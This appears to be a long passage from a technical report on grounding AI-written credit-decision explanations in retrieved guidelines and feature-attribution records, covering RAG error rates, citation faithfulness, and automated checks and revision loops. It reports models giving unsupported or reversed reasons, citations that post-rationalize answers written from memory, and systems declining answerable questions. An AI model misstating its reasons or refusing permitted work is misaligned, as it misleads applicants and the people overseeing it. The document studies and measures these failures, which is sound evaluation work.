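Suppose the search returns a guideline stating that borrowers default more often on loans of over 36 months, and the model writes:

> Longer loans default more often [1]. The length of your loan raised your estimated risk the most [1].

The guideline supports the first sentence but not the second, even though the second is true. Another applicant could also want a 48-month loan but have a record that gives the length a contribution of zero. A search for guidelines on 48-month loans would return the same passage for both applicants, so the only evidence that the length counted against the first applicant is the +0.24 in that applicant's record.

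Only an explanation record can support claims about the model, but it cannot confirm that what the model learned is true of the world. A contribution of +0.24 shows how the model scored this application, but the model may have learned a pattern that exists only in its training data. Showing that long loans default more often requires outside evidence that retrieval can supply, such as the bank's figures on past loans.

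An accurate letter can use both sources if it keeps their claims apart:

> The length of your loan (48 months) raised your estimated risk the most. According to our lending guidelines, borrowers default more often on loans longer than 36 months [1].

Joining these sentences with "because" would add a third claim that neither source supports. The predictive model had no access to the guidelines and may have learned to penalize long loans for another reason. For example, the people who took long loans in its training data may also have had unstable jobs.

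Retrieved text can contradict the record. The constructed applicant's lack of known savings lowered the estimate, but a search for guidelines on savings will probably return a passage that treats missing savings as a risk. Language models already tend to reverse unexpected signs like this one, and the passage would add the usual expectation to the prompt. It is safer for the program to search for background that matches the direction in the record, and to omit the background if nothing matches.

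Researchers call a text *grounded* if the supplied sources support what it states. For the loan letter, a groundedness check has to compare some sentences with the record and the others with the guidelines. The studies below measure only how well models use documents, so their error rates are relevant only to the sentences based on the guidelines.

### When the collection has no answer

If a bank's documents contain nothing about loan length, the model should leave the reason out, but it may instead supply one from its training.

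In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) measured how often this happens in three commercial retrieval products. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, then found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They kept these 18 as a test, since any answer to those questions had to come from the model's memory. They asked every question three times.

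| Product | Questions answered when the collection had no answer (%) | Questions declined overall (%) | Accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22.2 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini | 98.1 | 0.2 | 97.0 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 16.7 | 11.1 | 97.5 |

The products differ little in accuracy, so a buyer who looked only at the last column would not learn that the Gemini product almost never declined to answer when the documents did not support an answer. Its instructions required it to decline in those cases.

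CustomGPT.ai, which had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, employs Do Rosario and colleagues. However, their product alone did not receive the instruction to decline, and it came last of the three on their own overall score. With 18 questions, the gap between 16.7% and 22.2% amounts to three answers and means little. The gap between either figure and 98.1% is far too large to be chance. The Gemini product ran on a small, fast model with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the result may not apply to Google's larger models.

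Across the three products, 29 of the 74 answers given without a source (39%) were wrong, compared with 2–3% of all answers. The questions were about public facts, and a model that answers from memory would probably do much worse on questions about a bank's internal policy.

Retrieval is still useful. GPT-5.4, one of the underlying models, answered about 56% of the questions wrong without documents, while the retrieval products got only 2–3% wrong.

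What counts as a failure has changed since the method began. Lewis and colleagues reported that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in one set for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, and presented this as an advantage over systems that can only copy from a passage. This ability is useful in a quiz, but a bank's refusal letter misstates the bank's policy if it includes a correct statement about lending that isn't in the bank's documents.

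### Wrong passages and unused ones

A search can also return a passage that is on the right subject but wrong. If a bank shortened its maximum loan term last year and left the old guideline in the collection, a query about loan terms may well return that guideline. A model that copies it accurately will produce a false statement, even though the statement is grounded and properly cited.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models accept such passages. They first asked 15 systems questions without any documents and noted which questions each system answered correctly. They then supplied a passage with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer. One set of instructions told the systems to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if the documents seemed mistaken, while the other let them fall back on their internal knowledge.

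On trivia questions, the seven large models that companies offer as online services replaced a correct answer with the planted false one 22% of the time under the strict instruction and 10% under the looser one. The figures for four small open models were 37% and 25%. Four systems trained specifically to search did worst, at 48% and 38%, but Zhou and colleagues supplied the passages, so these systems could not search for better ones. Under the strict instruction, systems accepted the false statement 37% of the time when it was at the end of the passage and 30% when it was in the middle.

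These rates are well below those in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where an instruction to use only the document made every model adopt the false answer every time. That document was a single sentence, but Zhou and colleagues changed one statement in a longer passage, and the rest of the passage may have helped the models notice the error.

In a separate test with 500 questions and two small models, the strict instruction raised the adoption of planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points but did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that a correct passage fixed. A bank still has good reason to use the strict instruction, because the model's memory is no guide to the bank's rules. But the bank's letters will then repeat any errors in the documents, so someone has to maintain the collection.

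Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when the search finds the right passage. Zhou and colleagues also gave every system the unaltered passages, each of which supported the correct answer. The large models answered about 90% of the trivia questions correctly and the small open ones about 79%. Some of the remaining answers may have been right but worded in a way the scoring program did not recognize. In other cases, the model failed to use the passage, which can happen when what it learned in training overrides the text in the prompt.

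A model can also fail by refusing. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their company's product had declined to answer in a third of the cases where it lost points, even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

To fix such errors, a designer needs to know whether the search or the writing caused them. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test built on Canadian case law, helps separate the two by scoring the groundedness of each model's answers twice, once with passages that the search returned and once with passages only from the documents known to be correct. A bank could do the same with a few dozen past cases. If the letters are good when staff pick the guideline by hand and bad when the program picks it, rewriting the prompt won't help much.

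### Real sources, unsupported claims

Even when given the right passage, a model can write more than the passage supports. For example, it could turn "borrowers default more often on loans of over 36 months" into "loans of over 36 months are twice as likely to default" and still cite the passage.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that detects this kind of error. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and a language model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. Many of the legal questions come from an audit of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, but Fan and colleagues put them to general-purpose models. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for their factual claims. A judging program then opened the cited sources, including PDF files, and checked whether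 each one existed as described and whether it supported the claim.

One model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

The table shows the percentage of claims that failed at least one of the two checks.

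| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| The same with web search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| The same with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

Web search reduced errors in five of the six comparisons but made no difference for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. On the research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a false reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search is therefore much better at ensuring that a cited source exists than at ensuring that it supports the claim.

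Rates at a bank should be lower than these. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions on obscure material, and both models are now several versions old. The models also could not open PDF files from their search results, so they often cited papers without having the full text, whereas a bank's system puts the text of the guideline directly into the prompt. The rates also include some error from the judge, which agreed with human annotators on content for 87.9% of about 120 claims, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

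The follow-up questions matter for any system that lets applicants ask about a decision in a chat. Outside programming, errors became more common in later answers, apparently because models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

Other benchmarks supply the source text and check only whether the model stays within it, which is closer to writing from a guideline. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes a public ranking that has tracked departures from the source text since 2023. The paper reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when the text is relevant. Vectara, which runs the ranking, has introduced a more detailed version to keep up with newer models.

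*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) ranks models by their average accuracy on four benchmarks, including one that tests grounding in a supplied text and another that tests recall from training. A model can therefore rank highly because of its recall, which a grounded explanation is not supposed to rely on. The separate grounding score is the relevant one for choosing a model to write such explanations.

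### Citations that did not shape the answer

A citation can be accurate and still misrepresent where a statement came from. Lewis and colleagues saw an early sign of this when their system wrote a quiz clue that named two Hemingway novels. A particular passage strongly influenced the first word of each title, but no single passage strongly influenced the words that followed. The language model could complete "The Sun" to "The Sun Also Rises" on its own, so it evidently did not need a passage for the rest of the title.

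Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish *citation correctness* from *citation faithfulness*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a supporting document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as with a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*.

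Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model's citations identify the passages its answers came from. They had Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, answer questions, with citations, from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words from the answer into a different passage and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage, it was probably matching words instead of citing the source of its answer. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

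Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, noticed a problem with the last of these figures. If the first answer already cited a passage for another statement, the new answer will probably cite it again whether or not anyone has altered it. They repeated the experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added the missing comparison with unaltered passages. Simply counting citations of the altered passage gave rates of 79% to 90%. But the researchers had selected each passage because it already appeared in the original answer, so the high rates were not evidence of post-rationalization.

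The effect held up for relevant passages that the first answer did not cite, for which the comparison rate is zero. Khan and Bhuyan also counted a citation only if the model attached it to the same statement as before. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web texts. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

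These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+. The correction can't explain the difference, because the 57% figure did not need it, but the model, the prompt or the stricter way of counting might. The rates are also hard to interpret. A model that cites the altered passage may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage does contain the copied words. A citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful, because a model that answers from memory can pick the right document and keep citing it. The experiment measures how easily citations move, not the share that are unfaithful.

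Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web texts. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward for a correct answer is the same whichever passage the model cites.

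The purpose of a citation determines how much it matters whether the model relied on the source. When a letter cites a guideline for the claim that long loans default more often, the applicant needs to know whether the guideline supports the claim. Citation correctness is enough here, even if the model would have written the same sentence without the guideline.

If a language model itself refuses a loan and cites a guideline as its reason, the citation is a claim about why the model refused. Wallat and colleagues treat citations written along with an answer as a kind of self-explanation. A correct citation shows only that the guideline exists and fits the case. To find out whether the guideline affected the decision, the bank can resubmit the application with the guideline removed or changed. If the model then approves the loan, the guideline mattered, but a second refusal would not prove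 that it played no part.

### Recommendations and fact-checks

A film service can ground its explanations in a *knowledge graph*, a database of three-part facts like (Chopin, birthplace, Poland). Suppose a viewer liked one film, the service recommends another, and the graph lists the same director for both. A program can follow that link and have a language model write, "You liked the first film, and this one has the same director." Each film has its own identifier in the graph, so the program is less likely than a search by wording to fetch facts about a different film with a similar title.

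The sentence is true of the films but may have nothing to do with the recommendation. The service may have picked the second film because people with similar viewing histories watched it. A large graph connects almost any two popular films, so a program looking for a link will usually find one. To test whether the first film mattered, the service can delete it from the viewer's history and run the recommender again.

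Customer reviews can make an explanation more vivid by adding details, such as that reviewers enjoyed a film's slow pace. They are evidence of what some customers thought, but the search query can skew which opinions are retrieved. A search for reasons to watch a film returns favorable reviews even if most reviewers disliked it. Like the graph, the reviews do not show why the service recommended the film unless the recommender used them.

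Retrieval is better suited to fact-checking, because someone who reads that a claim is false mostly wants to know whether the evidence contradicts it and cares less about how the system reached its verdict.

Bordea (2025), in *Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs*, had four small models judge 500 claims from supplied evidence and explain their verdicts. The best of them, Mistral 7B, judged about 60–70% of the claims correctly. Gemma tended to add general information that was not in the evidence, and Mistral sometimes added outside context. On the numerical claims, the explanations matched the evidence much better when the prompt already contained the correct verdict. A model can apparently stick to the evidence more easily when it only has to defend a verdict than when it also has to reach one, which is a reason to separate the two tasks. But the study is weak support for this, because the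 models were old even in 2025 and they scored one another's explanations, sometimes taking off points just for length.

### What grounding costs in flexibility

A system that writes only from its collection cannot answer questions the collection does not cover. If an applicant asks how a refusal affects their credit rating and the bank's documents do not address it, the system cannot answer, even though any general-purpose chatbot could give a reasonable answer.

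Systems also decline questions they could answer. CustomGPT.ai's product refused 11.1% of the questions in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, but the collection lacked answers to only 1.8%. It therefore withheld answers to roughly one in ten questions that the documents could answer. OpenAI's product did so for about one in fifty, with a similar rate of unsupported answers. A system can therefore be cautious about gaps without withholding that many useful answers, and designers should measure both how it handles gaps and how many useful answers it withholds. In Khan and Bhuyan's study, models told to reply "I don't know" when the passages fell short did so for between 15% and 52% of questions, though the simple word-based search may often have failed to find the answer.

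The system's explanations depend on the quality and age of the documents. This is partly an advantage, because a bank can replace a guideline in minutes, while outdated information stays in a language model until someone retrains it. But the bank has to remove the old version, or the search may return both.

Retrieved passages also tend to be generic. A guideline on long loans may not cover this applicant's circumstances, such as having a permanent job and wanting the loan for a car they need for work. The model can mention these details, but if it explains how they affect the risk, it is again writing from memory. Searching with more of the applicant's details may find a more specific passage, if the bank has written one.

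Finally, retrieval adds delay because the program has to search before the model can start writing, and the model then has to process a longer prompt. In the original method, the model also had to process each selected passage separately. The delay is a nuisance in a chat but hardly matters for a mailed letter.

For the loan letter, the bank can avoid the delay and most search errors by doing the retrieval in advance. Twenty features with two directions each need 40 queries. A loan officer can check the passages once, discard the outdated ones and mark the cases where the guidelines give no reason. The program then looks up the approved passage for each entry in the record, and the language model only has to write the explanation from it. This is nearly a template, with the same advantages and the same inflexibility. A live search is more useful when applicants can ask their own questions,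 since nobody can prepare a passage for every question.

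## Checking an explanation after it is written

Strict prompts and retrieved passages control a language model's input, but its output can still misstate that input. For example, in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model and had phi-2, a small language model from 2023, explain one of its predictions. The prompt listed the four features that contributed most to the prediction and labeled each one "increases risk" or "decreases risk".

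The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% probability of default. The table compares five entries from the record with the narrative.

| Feature | Contribution to predicted risk | Claim in the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.1179 | Raised the risk |
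| Venture as purpose | −0.0720 | Raised the risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Raised the risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Raised the risk |

Three of the four reasons in the narrative were backward, and it omitted the largest reason, a loan as big as the applicant's yearly income. Age was not among the four features listed as drivers in the prompt, so phi-2 probably took it from the applicant's profile, which was also in the prompt.

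Pratama and Tseng suggest that phi-2's learned associations about credit overrode the record. That could explain the errors about age and the venture, but an association between high income and safe borrowing would have led phi-2 to state the direction of income's effect correctly. Perhaps phi-2 instead presented everything it mentioned as a cause of the high risk, much as the weaker models did in the audit of 2,000 narratives.

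One case cannot give a failure rate, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge, and phi-2 is far weaker than current models. But the case does show that a strict prompt is no guarantee. They propose three checks on the finished text:

- **Membership:** every feature that the text gives as a reason must be among the drivers in the prompt.
- **Direction:** the text must give each feature the same direction as the record.
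- **Coverage:** the text must mention the feature with the largest contribution.

The narrative fails all three checks, and any one of them would have blocked it. Pratama and Tseng say the checks need no further calls to a language model. That is true of the comparison itself, but a program first has to identify the claims in the text, and the claim that something raised a risk can be worded in many ways.

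### Turning prose back into a table

A second language model can list a narrative's claims without seeing the record, and a program can then compare the list with the record, as in the audit of 2,000 narratives. *How good is my story?* introduced this method. In that version, the list includes a value only if the text gives an exact number, and it also includes any reason the text gives for an effect.

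Withholding the record is sensible, because a model that could see the right answers might copy them instead of reading the text. (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, instead make the writing model tag its numbers, so that a program can read them directly.)

Suppose the applicant in the constructed loan case asked for €5,000, and a language model wrote:

> Your 48-month loan raised your estimated risk the most, followed by the €6,000 you asked for and your low checking balance. Your lack of savings raised it slightly.

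The comparison would look like this:

| Feature | Value in text / record | Direction in text / record | Rank in text / record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months / 48 months | Raised / raised | 1 / 1 |
| Loan amount | €6,000 / €5,000 | Raised / raised | 2 / 3 |
| Checking balance | No number / low | Raised / raised | 3 / 2 |
| Savings | No number / none known | Raised / lowered | 4 / 4 |

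Three of the four directions are correct, so sign accuracy is 75%. Rank accuracy is 50%, because swapping two features counts as two errors. A measure based on pairs would give a higher score, since five of the six pairs of features are in the right order.

Value accuracy depends on how the formula treats the two features without a number. Let $T$ be the set of features for which the text states a value, $x_j$ the stated value and $x_j^*$ the value in the record. *How good is my story?* averages over the stated values only:

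$$A_{\text{stated}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\mathbf 1[x_j=x_j^*].$$

A later study, He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, counts every unstated value as correct. For one narrative with $n$ features, their formula amounts to

$$A_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in T}\mathbf 1[x_j=x_j^*]+n-|T|\Bigr).$$

The example has one correct value, one wrong value and two unstated ones. The formula from *How good is my story?* gives a score of 1/2, or 0.50, and He and Martens's formula gives (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75.

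He and Martens's formula gives no credit for being specific. Deleting the correct "48-month" would leave the score at 0.75, and a letter with no numbers would get a perfect 1.00. The other formula would drop to zero without the "48-month", but it still rewards a writer for deleting a wrong number instead of correcting it. In both studies, the writer may omit values, which keeps the text from filling up with numbers. A bank could avoid rewarding vagueness by reporting both the share of values stated (here 50%) and the share of those that are correct (also 50%).

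Omitted features need a separate check because the original formula averages only over features that appear in the narrative. Leaving out the most important feature therefore affects the score only by shifting the ranks of the others. The check also does not cover descriptions without numbers, so it would not detect that "lack of savings" misdescribes "no known savings".

### How well the check detects errors

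*How good is my story?* tested the extraction step on 60 narratives that GPT-4o wrote from records with the contributions shuffled among the features. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by people, and 7 of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording. The eighth was the only false alarm among the 53 narratives assumed to be correct.

Shuffling usually creates several errors at once, so the result does not show that the check would detect a single reversed sign. In the human-written narratives, about 97% of directions and 94–97% of ranks were correct, which suggests that letters written by staff need checking too.

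A language model can also do the whole comparison. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) gave a verifier model both the record and the finished text. The verifier accepted or rejected the text and gave a reason, and the writing model revised rejected texts up to a fixed number of times. Without a verifier, the three small open models they tested as writers made errors in 22%, 33% and 41% of explanations. Three of the five tasks involved a model's overall behavior rather than a single decision, so the rates for letters could differ.

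The best pair had gpt-oss:20b as the writer and qwen3:30b as the verifier. The verifier judged 95.2% of 940 texts correctly, but accepting every text would have scored 77.8%, since only 209 were faulty. The accuracy and F1 score imply that the verifier accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty texts and rejected about 18 of the 731 sound ones. Faulty texts would therefore make up just under 4% of the accepted texts, compared with 22% of all texts.

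A model that wrote good explanations was not necessarily good at checking them. Qwen3:30b was the best verifier but the worst writer, while deepseek-r1:14b accepted too many faulty explanations to be a useful verifier. Mermigkis and colleagues always used different models for the two roles, so that the verifier would be more likely to catch mistakes typical of the writer.

A model verifier can flag an invented cause, which a comparison of values, signs and ranks cannot. But its own expectations also affect its verdicts. GPT-4o, for example, marked an answer wrong for faithfully repeating a passage's dangerous advice, and a verifier could similarly reject the true statement that having no known savings lowered someone's risk. It is safer to have a program compare the directions of effects and a model judge any added background.

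### Returning the errors to the writer

He and Martens used extraction to repair narratives automatically. They started with 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets on subjects such as credit, diabetes and football awards. Each narrative explained the four features with the largest SHAP values. They chose the worst of four batches written by an earlier DeepSeek model so that there would be more to improve. About 30 narratives failed the check at the start.

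They tested five designs. In every one, a language model extracted the claims, a program compared them with the record, and the model then revised the narrative:

- In the *Basic* design, the feedback named only the feature and the type of error, such as a wrong value for savings.
- In the *Critic* design, the feedback also said what to change, and a language model summarized these instructions.
- The *Critic-Rule* design gave the same instructions without the summary.
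- The *Coherent* and *Coherent-Rule* designs added a language model that suggested ways to make the prose smoother, one to each of the two Critic designs.

The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still failed the check after two revisions.

| Model | Basic | Critic | Critic-Rule | Coherent | Coherent-Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
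| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

The best result was Claude's in the Basic design, where failures fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The prompt still contained the record, so Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the correction themselves. The other three models did much better when the feedback included the correction. Having a language model summarize the instructions made little difference, so a bank could skip that step.

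Explicit instructions can also be too narrow. One narrative about a student mentioned four features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". In the Critic design, Claude received feedback to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. The sentences were already in order, so Claude left the narrative unchanged, including the misleading phrase.

### Why smoother prose was less accurate

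With Claude, the designs that included a fluency editor barely reduced the number of failures. Most of the harm was to rank accuracy. In the Coherent design, Claude's rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, while its sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 98.0%. Mistral's rank accuracy fell from about 90% to 75%.

The fluency editor's prompt contained the narrative but not the record, so nothing in its input showed that the order of the sentences carried information. One credit narrative discussed a favorable checking account, then unfavorable installment plans, then favorable employment. The editor flagged this order as disjointed and suggested moving the installment plans after all the favorable factors. The change would improve the flow but make the installment plans seem less important than the record showed. According to He and Martens, the editor could also suggest reversing a feature's effect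 to fit common sense.

The procedure made this worse. Without the editor, revision stopped as soon as a narrative passed the check, but with the editor, every narrative went through both revisions, so the model could turn a correct narrative into a wrong one.

Some of the fluency suggestions were useful. In one case, the editor removed "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential factor, where the word contradicted the ranking. A bank could keep such improvements by accepting a fluency edit only if the new text still passes the factual check. It could also state the ranks in the letter in words, such as "the second most important reason", so that reordering sentences wouldn't change the ranking. He and Martens tested neither change.

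### When the extraction model misreads the text

Some narratives failed the check only because the extraction model misread them. In a narrative about a football award, one factor "slightly" improved the team's chances and another gave a "minor" boost. The factors were in the right order, but the extraction model had to guess which word implied more importance.

He and Martens extended the Critic-Rule design to ten rounds to see whether more revision would help. Most of the improvement came in the first two revisions, though Llama needed about six. After the tenth round, 27 narratives across the five models still failed. He and Martens read them and attributed 23 of the failures to extraction errors, so further revision mostly meant trying to repair narratives that were arguably correct.

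They then had all five models extract the claims and took a majority vote. In the Basic design with Claude as the writer, this cut the remaining failures from 3 to 1. Voting also reduced failures for GPT-5 and Llama in every design. But in the Critic design with DeepSeek as the writer, failures rose from 5 to 9, apparently because weaker extractors outvoted DeepSeek.

Voting works best when the models make different mistakes, but here they often made the same ones. He and Martens examined 18 cases in which the vote still produced a wrong extraction. Three of the five models were wrong in 10 cases, four were wrong in 4 cases, and all five were wrong in 4 cases. If most models misread a ranking, many applicants probably will too, so rewriting the sentence is better than adding more models to the vote. Explaining fewer features also helps. After two revisions, GPT-5's rank accuracy was 97% with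 four features and 83% with eight.

He and Martens manually reviewed only the texts that the check had flagged, because the earlier test on shuffled records had found no missed errors. Outside the voting experiments, they also used the same model to write and to extract. So Claude's 3 failures are only the ones the check found, and some of the other 97 narratives may contain errors it missed.

### Swapping the predictor for a random one

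Another test checks whether the language model uses the evidence in its prompt at all. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve and had a language model explain its predictions. They then replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialized copy, which changed the contributions and other evidence in the prompt, and generated the explanations again. If the language model were only repeating general chemistry, the two explanations of each case would be very similar.

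A language model rated the agreement within 30 pairs from 1 to 5, where 5 means full agreement. The average was 1.83. Agreement was lowest on the conclusion (1.37) and highest on which points the explanations covered (2.53). Ramani and colleagues conclude that the explanations are strictly faithful to the evidence supplied.

The test supports only the weaker claim that the explanations are sensitive to the evidence. A writer that reversed every sign in the record would still pass, because its texts for the two predictors would be very different even though every direction was wrong. Some of the disagreement also arises simply because the prompt includes the predicted solubility. Language models vary their wording and emphasis even when the evidence is the same, so it would help to know how closely two explanations of the same record agree.

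Failing this test would be more informative than passing it, because explanations that barely changed would show that the writer was not using the record. A bank can run a stricter version by reversing one sign in a test record and checking that only the corresponding reason changes direction in the explanation.

*How good is my story?* ran a similar test, reversing every sign and the order of importance in its records. A writer that followed the altered records would have matched the original signs only about 4% of the time, given its usual error rate. The four models matched them 15% to 31% of the time, so they had often changed an implausible direction back to the expected one. Test cases for a checker should therefore include surprising records, because writers make the most errors on them.

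### What agreement with the record leaves out

The extraction model can list the reasons a narrative gives for an effect, but the record has nothing to compare them with. *How good is my story?* tried *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens, in which token $i$ has probability $p_i$ given the tokens before it,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}.$$

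Perplexity can flag some implausible reasons, but it cannot detect a falsehood that sounds normal. It is almost three times as high for "Exercise is unhealthy" as for "Exercise is healthy", and when the researchers rewrote 47 extracted reasons to make them less sensible, it rose for all but five. But it did not rise consistently for the reasons that models invented to explain reversed records, and for two of the four models it fell, apparently because the false claims were plausibly worded. The list of extracted reasons is still useful, because staff can read it or compare it with approved background.

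The phi-2 narrative also made claims that the three checks don't cover. It said the applicant resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership, and it recommended monitoring their credit history. The record supports neither statement. Supporting the comparison would require data on other borrowers.

Tone and emphasis can also mislead even when every value, sign and rank is correct. A letter could say that the applicant's age "greatly" lowered the risk, although its contribution was only −0.0092. A program could catch this by allowing "greatly" only for contributions above a certain size, but it would need such a rule for every word that suggests size.

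An accurate letter also reproduces any fault in the record. Pratama and Tseng made their record by averaging SHAP values with scores from LIME, a method that makes many small changes to a case and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Overall, the two methods agreed on eight of the top ten features but only one of the top three. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the scores can produce a ranking that neither method gave, and a letter can still match that ranking perfectly.

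Pratama and Tseng also worry that the sign of a feature's contribution is unstable. Income's contribution had its more common sign in only 53% of the cases they examined. But applicants' incomes differ, so even a perfectly reliable method could show that income helped half of them and hurt the other half. Recomputing the record several times for the same applicant would be a better test of stability.

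Even when the record is stable, a letter based on it can leave out something an applicant would want to know. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features because the loan grade already reflected the applicant's credit history. A letter based on the largest contributions would mention the grade but not the default that may have lowered it. The check would also confirm that a letter copied the 94% probability correctly, even though the credit model's probabilities had failed Pratama and Tseng's own accuracy test.

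### When to retry, use a template or ask a person

Pratama and Tseng recommend sending a fixed template when a narrative fails the checks. A bank can allow a few revisions first, but it needs to limit their number, because a narrative that passes after many failures is less trustworthy than one that passes the first time.

Mermigkis and colleagues' best verifier accepted about 13% of faulty texts and 97.5% of sound ones. At those rates, if one draft in ten is faulty, about 1.5% of the accepted drafts will be faulty, but if the record is so surprising that nine in ten are faulty, more than half of the accepted drafts will be. When drafts for a case keep failing, most drafts for that case are probably faulty, so further retries mostly give the verifier more chances to accept a faulty draft. Feedback that includes the correction makes a sound draft more likely, but He and Martens found little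 improvement after two revisions for most models.

A reasonable procedure for the loan letter is:

1. Before writing, check the record. If the labels are uncertain, or if two explanation methods disagree about the direction of a main reason, send the case to a member of staff.
2. Have the language model write the letter, then check membership, direction, coverage, values and ranks.
3. If the letter fails, return it with the correct entries from the record, at most twice. Run every check again after each revision, including revisions for style.
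4. If it still fails, send the template letter.
5. If no template frame fits the case, such as a refusal in which all the main features were favorable, send the case to a member of staff.

The checks can be strict, because a false alarm only makes the letter somewhat stiffer, while a missed error gives an applicant a false reason. Staff should also read a random sample of the letters that passed to estimate how many errors the checks miss.

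## How readers judge template and free-form explanations

When a narrative keeps failing its checks, the applicant gets a template letter instead. That letter is less likely to give a false reason, but readers may like it less, since people in most studies prefer what a language model writes. They often prefer it even when it is wrong, so it is less clear that they are better off with it.

### Twenty conversations about loans and diabetes

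The study closest to the loan case is by Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 excerpts from earlier conversations in which people had questioned a system about a credit decision or a diabetes risk score. The system had answered from templates. Feustel and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the same prediction, explanation, conversation and question, and told it to answer from that material alone. (The paper names the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.)

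Nine AI experts and 11 lay people then rated both answers from 1 to 5 on coherence, usefulness and factual correctness. Coherence meant how well an answer fit into the conversation, and usefulness meant how much it helped the rater understand the decision. For factual correctness, raters had to count any information that was not in the supplied material as an error, however plausible.

| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, model | Lay people, template | Lay people, model |
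|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both experts and lay people thought the model's answers were more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Only the experts saw a difference in correctness, and they favored the templates. The lay people's scores differed by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42), although according to the paper's abstract they found the model more accurate.

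The experts' correctness ratings for the language model depended on what it had to explain. The model scored about as high as the template when it rephrased written background knowledge (4.60 against 4.52), somewhat lower when it described similar past cases (4.20 against 4.60), and lower still on counterfactuals (3.68 against 4.49). It scored lowest on SHAP values, with 2.35 against the template's 4.55. This fits the earlier evidence that language models copy text reliably but make more mistakes when they have to interpret a number.

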